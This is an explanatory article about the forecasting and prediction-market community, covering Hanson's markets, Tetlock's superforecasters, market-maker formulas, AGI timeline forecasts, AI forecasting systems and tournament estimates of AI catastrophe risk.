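# The forecasting and prediction-market community and its role in debates about AI risk

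## Who are the forecasters, and how do they turn judgement into probabilities?

Judgemental forecasting means putting numerical probabilities on future events and then checking them against what happened. A loose community has formed around it since about 2010. Some members compete in forecasting tournaments. Others trade on prediction markets, buying and selling contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so the price can serve as a probability. A smaller number study how well these methods work. The main institutions are Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by people with outstanding records; the websites Metaculus and Manifold; the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which surveys experts and proven forecasters about long-range risks; and Manifest, a yearly festival in Berkeley, California. The community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the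 most good with given resources, and with the rationalists, a movement around the website LessWrong and related blogs whose members care about sound reasoning and worried early about AI. Partly because of these overlaps, forecasters have spent years estimating when advanced AI will arrive and how likely it is to end in disaster.

They make those estimates with methods developed for quite different questions, such as elections, printer sales and changes of government. The economist Robin Hanson made much of the case for prediction markets, while most of the evidence on how well people forecast comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

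### Hanson's case for betting

Hanson, of George Mason University, has argued since the 1990s that betting markets are the best available way to pool what many people know. Anyone who thinks a price is wrong can profit by trading against it, which moves the price towards their view. People who know little either stay out or lose their money. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) cites evidence that such markets work. The Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange for bets on US presidential elections, had been more accurate than major opinion polls in 451 of 591 comparisons, and markets inside Hewlett-Packard had beaten the company's official sales forecasts six times out of eight. These questions had plenty of data and were answered within months, so the results may not carry over to questions about the 2040s.

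In *Futarchy*, Hanson proposes using such markets to choose government policy. Voters and their representatives would still set the goals by defining a measure of national welfare, perhaps GDP with health, leisure and inequality added, while speculators would choose the means. For each proposed policy, traders would bet on welfare if it passes and, separately, on welfare if it does not. The exchange would refund bets whose condition was not met. The policy would become law if prices clearly showed higher expected welfare with it than without it. No country has tried the scheme. In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, Hanson (2013) works through thirty-three design issues. The economist Tyler Cowen has raised a more basic doubt about whether values and beliefs can be separated so easily.

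In 2001 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began funding work on a market for policy questions, which became the Policy Analysis Market. Hanson, who worked on the project, writes in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* that the plan was to cover eight nations in the Middle East. Traders would forecast each nation's military activity, political instability and economic growth, quarter by quarter, along with American involvement there. They could also bet on combinations, such as how a withdrawal of US troops from Saudi Arabia would affect stability in neighbouring countries. The team had budgeted only $50,000 to subsidise trading and limited individual bets to a few tens of dollars.

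On 28 July 2003, five weeks before a trial with a hundred testers, two senators accused the Pentagon of planning to let people bet on terrorist attacks. The secretary of defense cancelled the programme the next morning. Hanson calls the accusation false, and it was false of the core markets. But the senators' complaint had some basis, because the project's website had shown sample bets on the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack, faintly in a background image. Hanson adds that nobody from Congress asked whether the team could drop the offending parts.

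### Tetlock's tournaments

Tetlock, now at the University of Pennsylvania, suspected that political experts were getting away with vague predictions. "Might happen" can mean 10% or 90%, and a pundit who turns out wrong can say that the event nearly happened, or still will. So he asked 284 experts for about 29,000 numerical predictions and reported the results in a 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts were overconfident and struggled to beat even simple statistical models. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) notes that they took part anonymously, with no public winners and losers, so the study measured typical effort and not the best that people can do. That is a more careful reading than the common one, which takes the book as proof that experts do no better than chance.

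In 2011, IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, had five university teams compete at forecasting world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of them, the Good Judgment Project. IARPA ranked the teams by Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not, while one who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

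The squaring matters, because it makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster really believes 80%. If she reports 80%, she expects to score 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she exaggerates to 100%, she scores 0 when she is right and 1 when she is wrong, and so expects 0.20. Any other departure from her true belief also costs her something. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper". (The project's own papers add up the squared gaps for both outcomes, "yes" and "no", which doubles every score. The figures below are on the simpler scale.)

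*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments from the first two years of the contest. The researchers started with 2,246 volunteers, mostly American, 83% of them men, all with at least a bachelor's degree. They scored them on 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 2012. They randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, with or without about 45 minutes of training, which included advice to start from how often similar events had happened before. Both training and teamwork improved accuracy, and the effects lasted through the season.

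After the first year, the researchers put the top 2% of forecasters, sixty people, in five elite teams. These were the first superforecasters, a word that now means people whose past forecasts of world events, scored in tournaments, were among the most accurate. In the second year, their forecasts from the first week of a question had an average score of 0.125. Untrained people working alone averaged 0.23, hardly better than they would have scored by answering 50% to every question. By the last week, the averages were 0.035 for the superforecasters and 0.13 for the untrained people.

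The first year's winners did not slip back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if they had merely been lucky. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports the same for the following year. This is good evidence of skill but weaker evidence about where the skill comes from, because the sixty gained a flattering label and excellent teammates at the same time. Tetlock and colleagues concede that nobody knows how well ordinary forecasters would have done with the same label.

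The rest of the project's advantage came from how the team combined forecasts statistically. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes the method, which the team developed over four years, using more than 500 events and over a million forecasts. They gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, averaged the forecasts as odds, and then usually pushed the average further from 50%. They did this because each person holds only part of the available information. If ten people arrive at 70% using different evidence, their combined evidence probably justifies more than 70%. Squaring the odds, for instance, would turn 70% into about 84%. The team used past questions to estimate how far to push the average.

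With this method, the project's best forecasts beat the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60%, and beat the other university teams by 40%. They were on the right side of 50% on 86.2% of all daily forecasts, but this figure overstates their skill because it includes the final days of each question, when the answer is often obvious. The comparisons with rivals are stronger evidence because everyone faced the same questions on the same days.

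The project also tested Hanson's claim directly. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to forecast 261 events, either by trading in a market or by stating probabilities in a poll. Market prices beat the plain average of the polls, but team forecasts beat the market once the researchers weighted and adjusted them in the way just described. Tetlock said in Penn Almanac's *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets* that in theory markets should "always win". The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions, and most questions about advanced AI are long-running.

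### How a market maker sets a price

In a poll, people state their probabilities outright. In a market, they only buy and sell, and on an obscure question there may be nobody to trade with. Hanson's remedy was an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and changes its price after each sale. His version, the logarithmic market scoring rule, works from a single formula. Let *y* and *n* be the numbers of YES and NO shares sold so far, where each share pays 1 if it turns out right. The market maker's running total is

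C = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

and a trader pays the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The number *b* sets the market's liquidity, meaning how much trading it takes to move the price. The price of YES, which is also the market's probability, is e^(y/b) divided by the sum in the brackets.

In a new market with b = 100, nobody has bought anything, the price is 50%, and C is 100 × ln 2, or 69.3. If a trader buys 50 YES shares, C rises to 97.4, so she pays the difference, about 28.1, and the price moves to about 62%. If the event happens, she collects 50, for a profit of 21.9. Otherwise she loses her 28.1. If she thinks the true chance is 62%, she stops here, because the next share would cost more than she thinks it is worth. If she thinks it is 70%, she keeps buying. The price stops moving when nobody with money to spare thinks it is wrong enough to be worth a trade. With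 b = 1,000, the same purchase would have moved the price only to 51%.

The name "scoring rule" reflects the fact that each trader in effect receives a score for her own forecast and pays the score of the forecast she replaced. The trader's profit of 21.9 is 100 × ln(0.62/0.50), where 0.62 is her probability and 0.50 is the one she found. Her possible loss comes from the same calculation with the probabilities of NO. Over a chain of trades, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving only those for the first and last prices. The market's sponsor therefore knows in advance the most it can lose, 69.3 in this example, however many people trade.

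Manifold uses a different rule, adapted from Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange. The market maker holds a pool of YES and NO shares. In the simplest case, it keeps the product of the two numbers constant, and the probability of YES is the number of NO shares divided by the total number of shares in the pool. The essay *Designing Prediction Markets* derives the rule from the requirement that each tiny fraction of a share be priced at the current probability. If the pool starts with 100 shares of each kind and a trader bets 28.1 on YES, the market maker creates 28.1 new shares of each kind, keeps all the NO shares, and gives the trader YES shares until the product is back at 10,000. The trader gets 50 shares and the price ends at 62%, almost exactly as under Hanson's rule.

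The two designs differ at extreme prices. Pushing a price from 50% to 99% costs about 391 under Hanson's rule and about 895 in this pool. A sponsor can lose up to 100 in the pool, compared with 69.3 under Hanson's rule. Frongillo, Papireddygari and Waggoner (2023), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of CFMMs and Equivalence to Prediction Markets*, proved that any well-behaved pool of this type corresponds to a cost formula like Hanson's, and vice versa. Manifold's full version adds weights, so that a creator who thinks an event has a 20% chance can open the market at 20%, as Manifold's *Guide to Market Types* explains.

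### The platforms

Metaculus collects forecasts without trading. Its staff and users write questions with detailed resolution criteria, the rules for settling each question, and anyone with an account can enter a probability and revise it later. Metaculus says its main figure, the community prediction, is a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. It has also published a second figure, for which it weighted forecasts by past performance and moved the result away from 50%, much as the Good Judgment Project did.

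Metaculus scores forecasts with logarithms, whereas the Brier score uses squares. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who gave 100% to what happened gets a raw score of 0, and one who gave it 0% gets minus infinity. The worst possible Brier score is 1, so false certainty is penalised far more heavily on Metaculus. The site converts the raw scores into two that are easier to interpret, announced in *Metaculus Introduces New Forecast Scores*. The Baseline score compares a forecaster with chance, and the Peer score compares her with everyone else on the question.

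Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded Manifold, which opened in December 2021, to make creating a market as easy as creating a Twitter poll. Its currency, mana, is play money that users cannot turn into cash, and new users start with 1,000. Any user can open a market on anything, including whether a friend will finish *War and Peace*, and later decides the outcome, though moderators can step in. The markets therefore vary widely in subject and quality. A price may reflect the views of two hundred informed traders or five casual ones, and on a loosely worded question it partly reflects guesses about how the creator will rule. The founders argued that play money works if it is scarce, because people who bet well end up with more mana and so have more influence over later prices.

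Traders on Polymarket and Kalshi bet real money. Polymarket runs on cryptocurrency, and Kalshi is a federally regulated US exchange. Both match buyers with sellers through an order book, as a stock exchange does. They have turned Hanson's academic idea into a large industry, and much of the trading is on sport and elections. In October 2025 the owner of the New York Stock Exchange agreed to invest up to $2 billion in Polymarket.

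Their AI contracts cover rankings and company announcements, with an answer due fairly soon. In a recurring one on Polymarket, traders bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of the month, as measured by scores on a public leaderboard where users vote between anonymous answers. Other contracts in 2025 covered whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 by a given date, and whether Anthropic or OpenAI would go public first.

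A contract that will pay $1 in ten years is worth about 68 cents today at 4% interest, so a trader who is 95% sure of winning should offer only about 64 cents. Unless the exchange pays interest on the stake, the price of a distant event will understate its probability, even when all traders agree on it. Long-range questions about artificial general intelligence are therefore better suited to Metaculus than to prediction markets. Markets are even less suited to questions about human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect.

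### Astral Codex Ten

Much of the audience for forecasting and prediction markets came from Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. He spent years publishing predictions with probabilities and grading himself in public. He wrote regularly about prediction markets when few journalists did, and his grant programme gave Manifold some of its first funding. His writing also included criticism. *Play Money And Reputation Systems* argued that play money is really a reputation system, and that a trader's profits on Manifold were a better guide to skill than the points Metaculus awarded at the time.

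In Alexander's yearly contest, readers assigned probabilities to a few dozen events of the coming year, from wars to prices to new AI models, and he published the scores when the year was over. The contest now runs on Metaculus. In the 2026 edition, readers supplied the questions, prizes totalled $10,000, and AI systems could compete through their own accounts.

The contests also let thousands of people see how a crowd compares with its members. Part of the crowd's advantage is arithmetic. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, an averaged forecast always does at least as well as the average of the individual scores. Suppose one entrant says 60% and another says 100%. If the event happens, they score 0.16 and 0, which averages 0.08, while their averaged forecast of 80% scores 0.04. If it does not happen, their scores average 0.68 and the 80% forecast scores 0.64. This doesn't guarantee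 that the averaged forecast will beat most of the forecasters, but in Alexander's contest on the events of 2022, the pooled forecast finished ahead of most of the several hundred people who had gone into it. A minority beat the pool, but one year's scores are not enough to determine which of them were skilled and which were lucky.

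## When do forecasters expect AGI, and how accurate have they been about AI progress?

Forecasts for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, range from 2027 to the middle of the century. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about the pace of progress and partly because they define AGI differently.

### The Metaculus and Manifold questions

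Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI. Anthony Aguirre's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has the easier criteria. A single system must pass a typed Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. It must also score 90% on common-sense puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and match the top quarter of students on the maths section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Finally, it must learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms.

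The bar for "general AI" is higher. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which mirrors the Metaculus question, lists the criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that allows images and audio. It must average 90% on a large exam covering many subjects, with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. It must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, given a suitable robot body and written instructions. The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system, when its developers credibly state that it qualifies, or when a three-person committee votes that it does.

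Since a system has to pass every test, the date depends largely on the hardest one. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the three screen-based tests a 90% chance of being passed by 2028, and the model-car test a 30% chance. If the four are independent, the chance that all are passed by then is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 22%. Without the model-car test, it would be 73%. The weaker question allows a system fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data. Models trained on much of the internet have almost certainly seen more, so they would probably not qualify, however good they are at maths.

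*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, finds the harder definition both too strict and too lax. Robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so AI could be doing most remote work well before it passes the car test. But none of the tests involves a long project or a new scientific idea, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

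In 2020, the median forecast put general AI about 50 years away. According to 80,000 Hours, the median had come down to 2033 by February 2026, though that was two years later than it had been a year before. In the second half of 2026, the median on Metaculus was earlier again, at November 2030, with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036.

The median forecast for weakly general AI has moved back and forth. The Decoder, a technology news site, once reported it as January 2026, but that date passed without the question resolving. The median was October 2027 in October 2025, June 2028 on Metaculus in June 2026, and September 2027 later that year, when the question was still open. The SAT clause is more likely to be the obstacle to resolution than any weakness at school mathematics.

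Manifold's figures are harder to interpret. Its mirror of the general AI question showed 2036 in April 2026. Its main AGI market, *AGI When?*, which depends on a demanding Turing test, showed 2032 in December 2025 and 2046 the following May. No AI development in those months would justify a fourteen-year delay. The displayed year is an average weighted by probability, and traders use 2049 to mean "2049 or later". If they put 60% on 2028 and 40% on 2049, the site would show 2036, even though they gave that year no chance. Some traders may also be betting that AI will fail this particular test, rather than that AGI is far away. One argued that no company would train an AI to lie as well as the test requires.

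### Why LEAP's dates are later

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the 20 April to 11 May 2026 wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Under LEAP's definition, an AGI system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

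Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, and then a year for this, assuming it happens. The median expert and the median superforecaster both said 80%. For the year, the median expert said 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and three-quarters before 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

News reports tend to leave out the condition. Someone who held exactly the median expert's views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (half of 80%) and a 50% chance by about 2057.

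These dates and those on Metaculus are for different events. LEAP's definition has no model-car test, but it does have a price limit, and a single profession that AI couldn't handle would be enough to delay the date. LEAP also asks when a majority of a panel will agree that the definition has been met, which could be well after the technology arrives. The forecasters differ too. People choose whether to answer on Metaculus, and 80,000 Hours suspects that the AGI question attracts those unusually interested in AI. In a 2022 FRI tournament, superforecasters used the Metaculus definition and still gave only a 25% chance of AGI by the late 2040s. Definitions therefore can't explain the whole gap, although those forecasts came before ChatGPT.

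LEAP's members have raised their expectations for AI. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" by 2040, comparable to electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. The share among superforecasters started lower and rose more.

### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, mainly forecasts when AI will take over the work of AI companies' staff. Its best-known members are Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland, a leader of the forecasting team Samotsvety. They expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI can do AI research.

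*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence, far beyond human ability, during 2027. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median estimates were later. The forecast behind the scenario gave roughly a 25% chance that a "superhuman coder" would arrive in 2027. Many readers nevertheless took the title as a flat prediction.

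During 2025 their dates moved later. By the end of the year, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. They define an automated coder as AI that a leading AI company would keep using for coding even if the alternative were losing all its human software engineers. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that, among people who had published more than one forecast, almost all who changed their dates during 2025 made them later, while everyone who changed them between January and April 2026 made them earlier. These forecasters defined AGI in different ways, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than the specific years they gave.

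The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the medians forward to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than either expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) brought them forward again, to November 2027 and January 2030.

The August update also introduced a simple way to estimate the date from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, thought an automated coder would correspond to about 20, and assumed that the amount above 1 doubles every five months. That amount has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving May 2028. The starting figure is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4, while METR, a group that tests AI models, found at most 1.2 in a study and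 warned that its method probably underestimated uplift. Starting from 1.2 would delay the result by about a year.

In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Within days, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. That milestone is reached when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

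In August, even with Kokotajlo's settings, their own model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large AI-driven speed-up by November. One of the new estimates, February 2027, comes from running that model again and keeping only the runs that match METR's figure, which puts a lot of trust in a model that had just failed to predict the speed-up. Simpler extrapolations in the same post give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. But METR's estimate was the biggest factor in the change of view, and METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

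Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also graded their group's scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They compared its numbers with events and expressed the result as a speed, where 100% means that events are keeping pace with the scenario. Their estimate was about 65% in February, and they raised it to 75% in July and 70–90% in August. At 65%, the events that the scenario placed in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Scores on a standard coding test had risen more slowly than the scenario predicted, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead. For coding time horizons, a measure of how long a task AI can handle, the grade was 66% against their original graph and 104% against a corrected one. Independent judges might have been harsher on that point, but an error of 10–30% in speed is small for a scenario that many people dismissed as science fiction.

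### The record so far

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours and a member of the LEAP panel, published a wider comparison, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a more mixed picture. It grades predictions for the end of 2025 from a survey of 421 people, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and social media.

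| Measure and target date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics), end of 2025 | Survey median: 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | Survey median: 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding), end of 2025 | Survey median: 88% | 80.9% |
| METR time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
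| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Survey median: $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem, end of 2025 | Survey median: 2% | About 0.6% |

The time horizon here is the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Todd's forecast of 32% on FrontierMath was higher than most of the LEAP panel's forecasts, so the typical panelist was less accurate. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

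Todd's scorecard has a bias that he does not discuss. Events can show months early that a forecast for the end of 2026 is too low, but nobody can be sure that one is too high until the deadline. Any tally made in October will therefore overrepresent underestimates. His own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies, which he thinks may prove too high, was still unresolved. The survey does not have this problem because its deadline had passed. Its respondents did well on benchmarks, apart from Cybench, and badly on revenue. Half of them expected AI that beats people at every task by 2030, but those with the shortest timelines did no better than the others.

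The largest misses were in mathematics. The Millennium Problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of this kind. Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Alexander (2026) recalls in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave it a 5% chance of happening that year.

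In September, about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier forecasters still expected that proof in 2035 (*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

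One surprise can't refute a 5% forecast, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But misses about AI's abilities have mostly been in the same direction, and good forecasting habits help explain why. Superforecasters start from how often similar things have happened before. Between 2000 and the summer of 2026, mathematicians solved one Millennium Problem, or about 4% a year. Someone who started from that rate, allowed for the months already gone and adjusted upwards for better AI could easily arrive at 5%. This method works for coups and elections because next year's politicians are much like last year's. The AI systems of late 2026 were far more capable than those of 2025, so the past rate was little use for predicting what they would solve.

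Forecasters make a similar error when a quantity doubles steadily. When LEAP's experts made their forecasts in spring 2026, the METR time horizon was 1.5 hours. They predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. Kokotajlo and Lifland had recently estimated a doubling time of four to four and a half months, which would give about six hours. Todd says that many of his own early forecasts fell halfway between an older, slower trend and a faster one that began in 2024, because he couldn't tell whether the new pace would last. He had also treated every percentage point on a benchmark as equally hard, although going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

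Cautious forecasts have been more accurate on the economy. Todd and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and none has appeared. A new model can raise a benchmark score on the day of its release, but companies need time to reorganise their work around it, and benchmark tasks are much tidier than most jobs. Sceptics can fairly argue that LEAP's later AGI dates allow for this, because its definition of AGI covers whole occupations. However, even forecasters who were otherwise bullish about AI greatly underestimated revenue, which measures what customers will pay for.

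### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts. Companies such as FutureSearch and Preseen take a general model like ChatGPT or Claude and add a program that guides it through lengthy research. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a July 2026 trial in which Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. The system used several subagents, cited 212 sources and gave a 7% chance after five minutes, at a cost of $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5–10%. The three forecasts were similar, but nobody will know until 2040 whether any of them was right.

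ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), compares AI systems with people on questions that resolve sooner. Some questions come from standard data series, such as share prices or counts of armed conflict, and others come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and a forecasting site run by RAND. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranked a system from Cassi AI first, with entries from xAI and Google DeepMind close behind. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards what is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

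FRI found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between these systems and superforecasters, which is compatible with equal accuracy but doesn't prove it. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind entries, the figure is about 15%.

FRI last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it acknowledges that the statistical method it uses to bridge the gap since then becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment, which has a stake in the matter because it sells human forecasts, considers this disqualifying. Its *Not So Fast* also objects that the people in the 2024 sample worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although discussion and updating are central to how superforecasters work. The Good Judgment Project's randomised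 experiments support the objection about teamwork. FRI's result therefore applies to individual superforecasters, or to the median of their separate answers, and does not show how AI would do against a good team.

Good Judgment also suspects AI systems of copying market prices. FRI had earlier found that forecasts by one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions. Nobody has shown that the leading systems do the same, but a system that did would look skilled on any question with a well-informed market while adding nothing to the market's forecast. FRI planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment objected in advance that another one-off sample would also become outdated, and proposed a continuous public contest.

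Live tournaments avoid the problem of old human forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that Metaculus's professional forecasters were still ahead of individual bots in May. In that spring's Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions, people took the top two places and Preseen's system came third. By November, Alexander thought the best systems were at least as good as top humans on ordinary questions.

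He does not extend that judgement to questions about AI. The systems have underestimated AI progress year after year, as have human superforecasters, and they also gave the 5% forecast for a Millennium Problem. Some experts told him they saw no special problem to explain, though the answer about colds shows how the error could spread to other subjects. FutureSearch's system described halving colds by 2040 as an extraordinarily high bar "without transformative AI acceleration", but most of the AGI forecasts on Metaculus fall before 2040.

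## How likely do forecasters think an AI catastrophe is, and whose estimate should count?

Forecasters disagree even more about whether advanced AI will kill vast numbers of people than about when it will arrive. When FRI asked in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

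These figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. There were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Williams's write-up of the results on biological risks. Hadshar's write-up of the results on AI reverses the two numbers but includes answers from 88 superforecasters, so Williams must be right. About thirty of the experts specialised in AI. The rest worked on other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics, or on existential risk in general.

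The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters. Next, the two groups worked together in mixed teams. Finally, participants read another team's arguments and revised their forecasts one last time. FRI gave prizes for good written arguments because it wanted to see whether either group could persuade the other.

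The tournament also had to reward accuracy on questions about 2050 and 2100, which nobody could score for decades. It used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, earning more the closer those predictions were. This rewards people for knowing what the group thinks, which helps only if the group tends to be right.

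| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people are left. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. They did not regard 0.38% as negligible. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters, both groups gave AI the largest share.

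Part of the gap comes from different views about when AGI will arrive. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that it arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, so the experts' figure fell from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because fewer people answered.) For extinction by 2200, under the same assumption, the experts' median was 7%, a little more than twice the superforecasters' 3%.

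Four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when their forecasts can't soon be proved wrong. In support, they report that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. But misjudging other people's opinions doesn't mean their own forecasts about AI are wrong.

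The discussions also had practical problems. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the arguments in the meantime. Another had wanted calls instead of comment threads. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

All these figures also depend on how well people can express very small probabilities. FRI asked members of the public similar questions, and their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. Someone who considers extinction "possible but very unlikely" may write 1% on one form and one in many millions on another. An FRI employee thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible, since superforecasters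 are used to probabilities and most experts already had a view. That is plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that even a small fraction of it would matter. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events.

### The adversarial collaboration

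Some critics of the XPT thought that the superforecasters had not spent enough time on the case for AI risk. FRI tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe recruiting eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the XPT. The other eleven participants were concerned about AI risk, and the researchers expected them to put it above 10%. Most were AI safety researchers or people with similar knowledge. Because the participants were chosen for their strong disagreement, the gap between the groups was bound to be larger than in the XPT.

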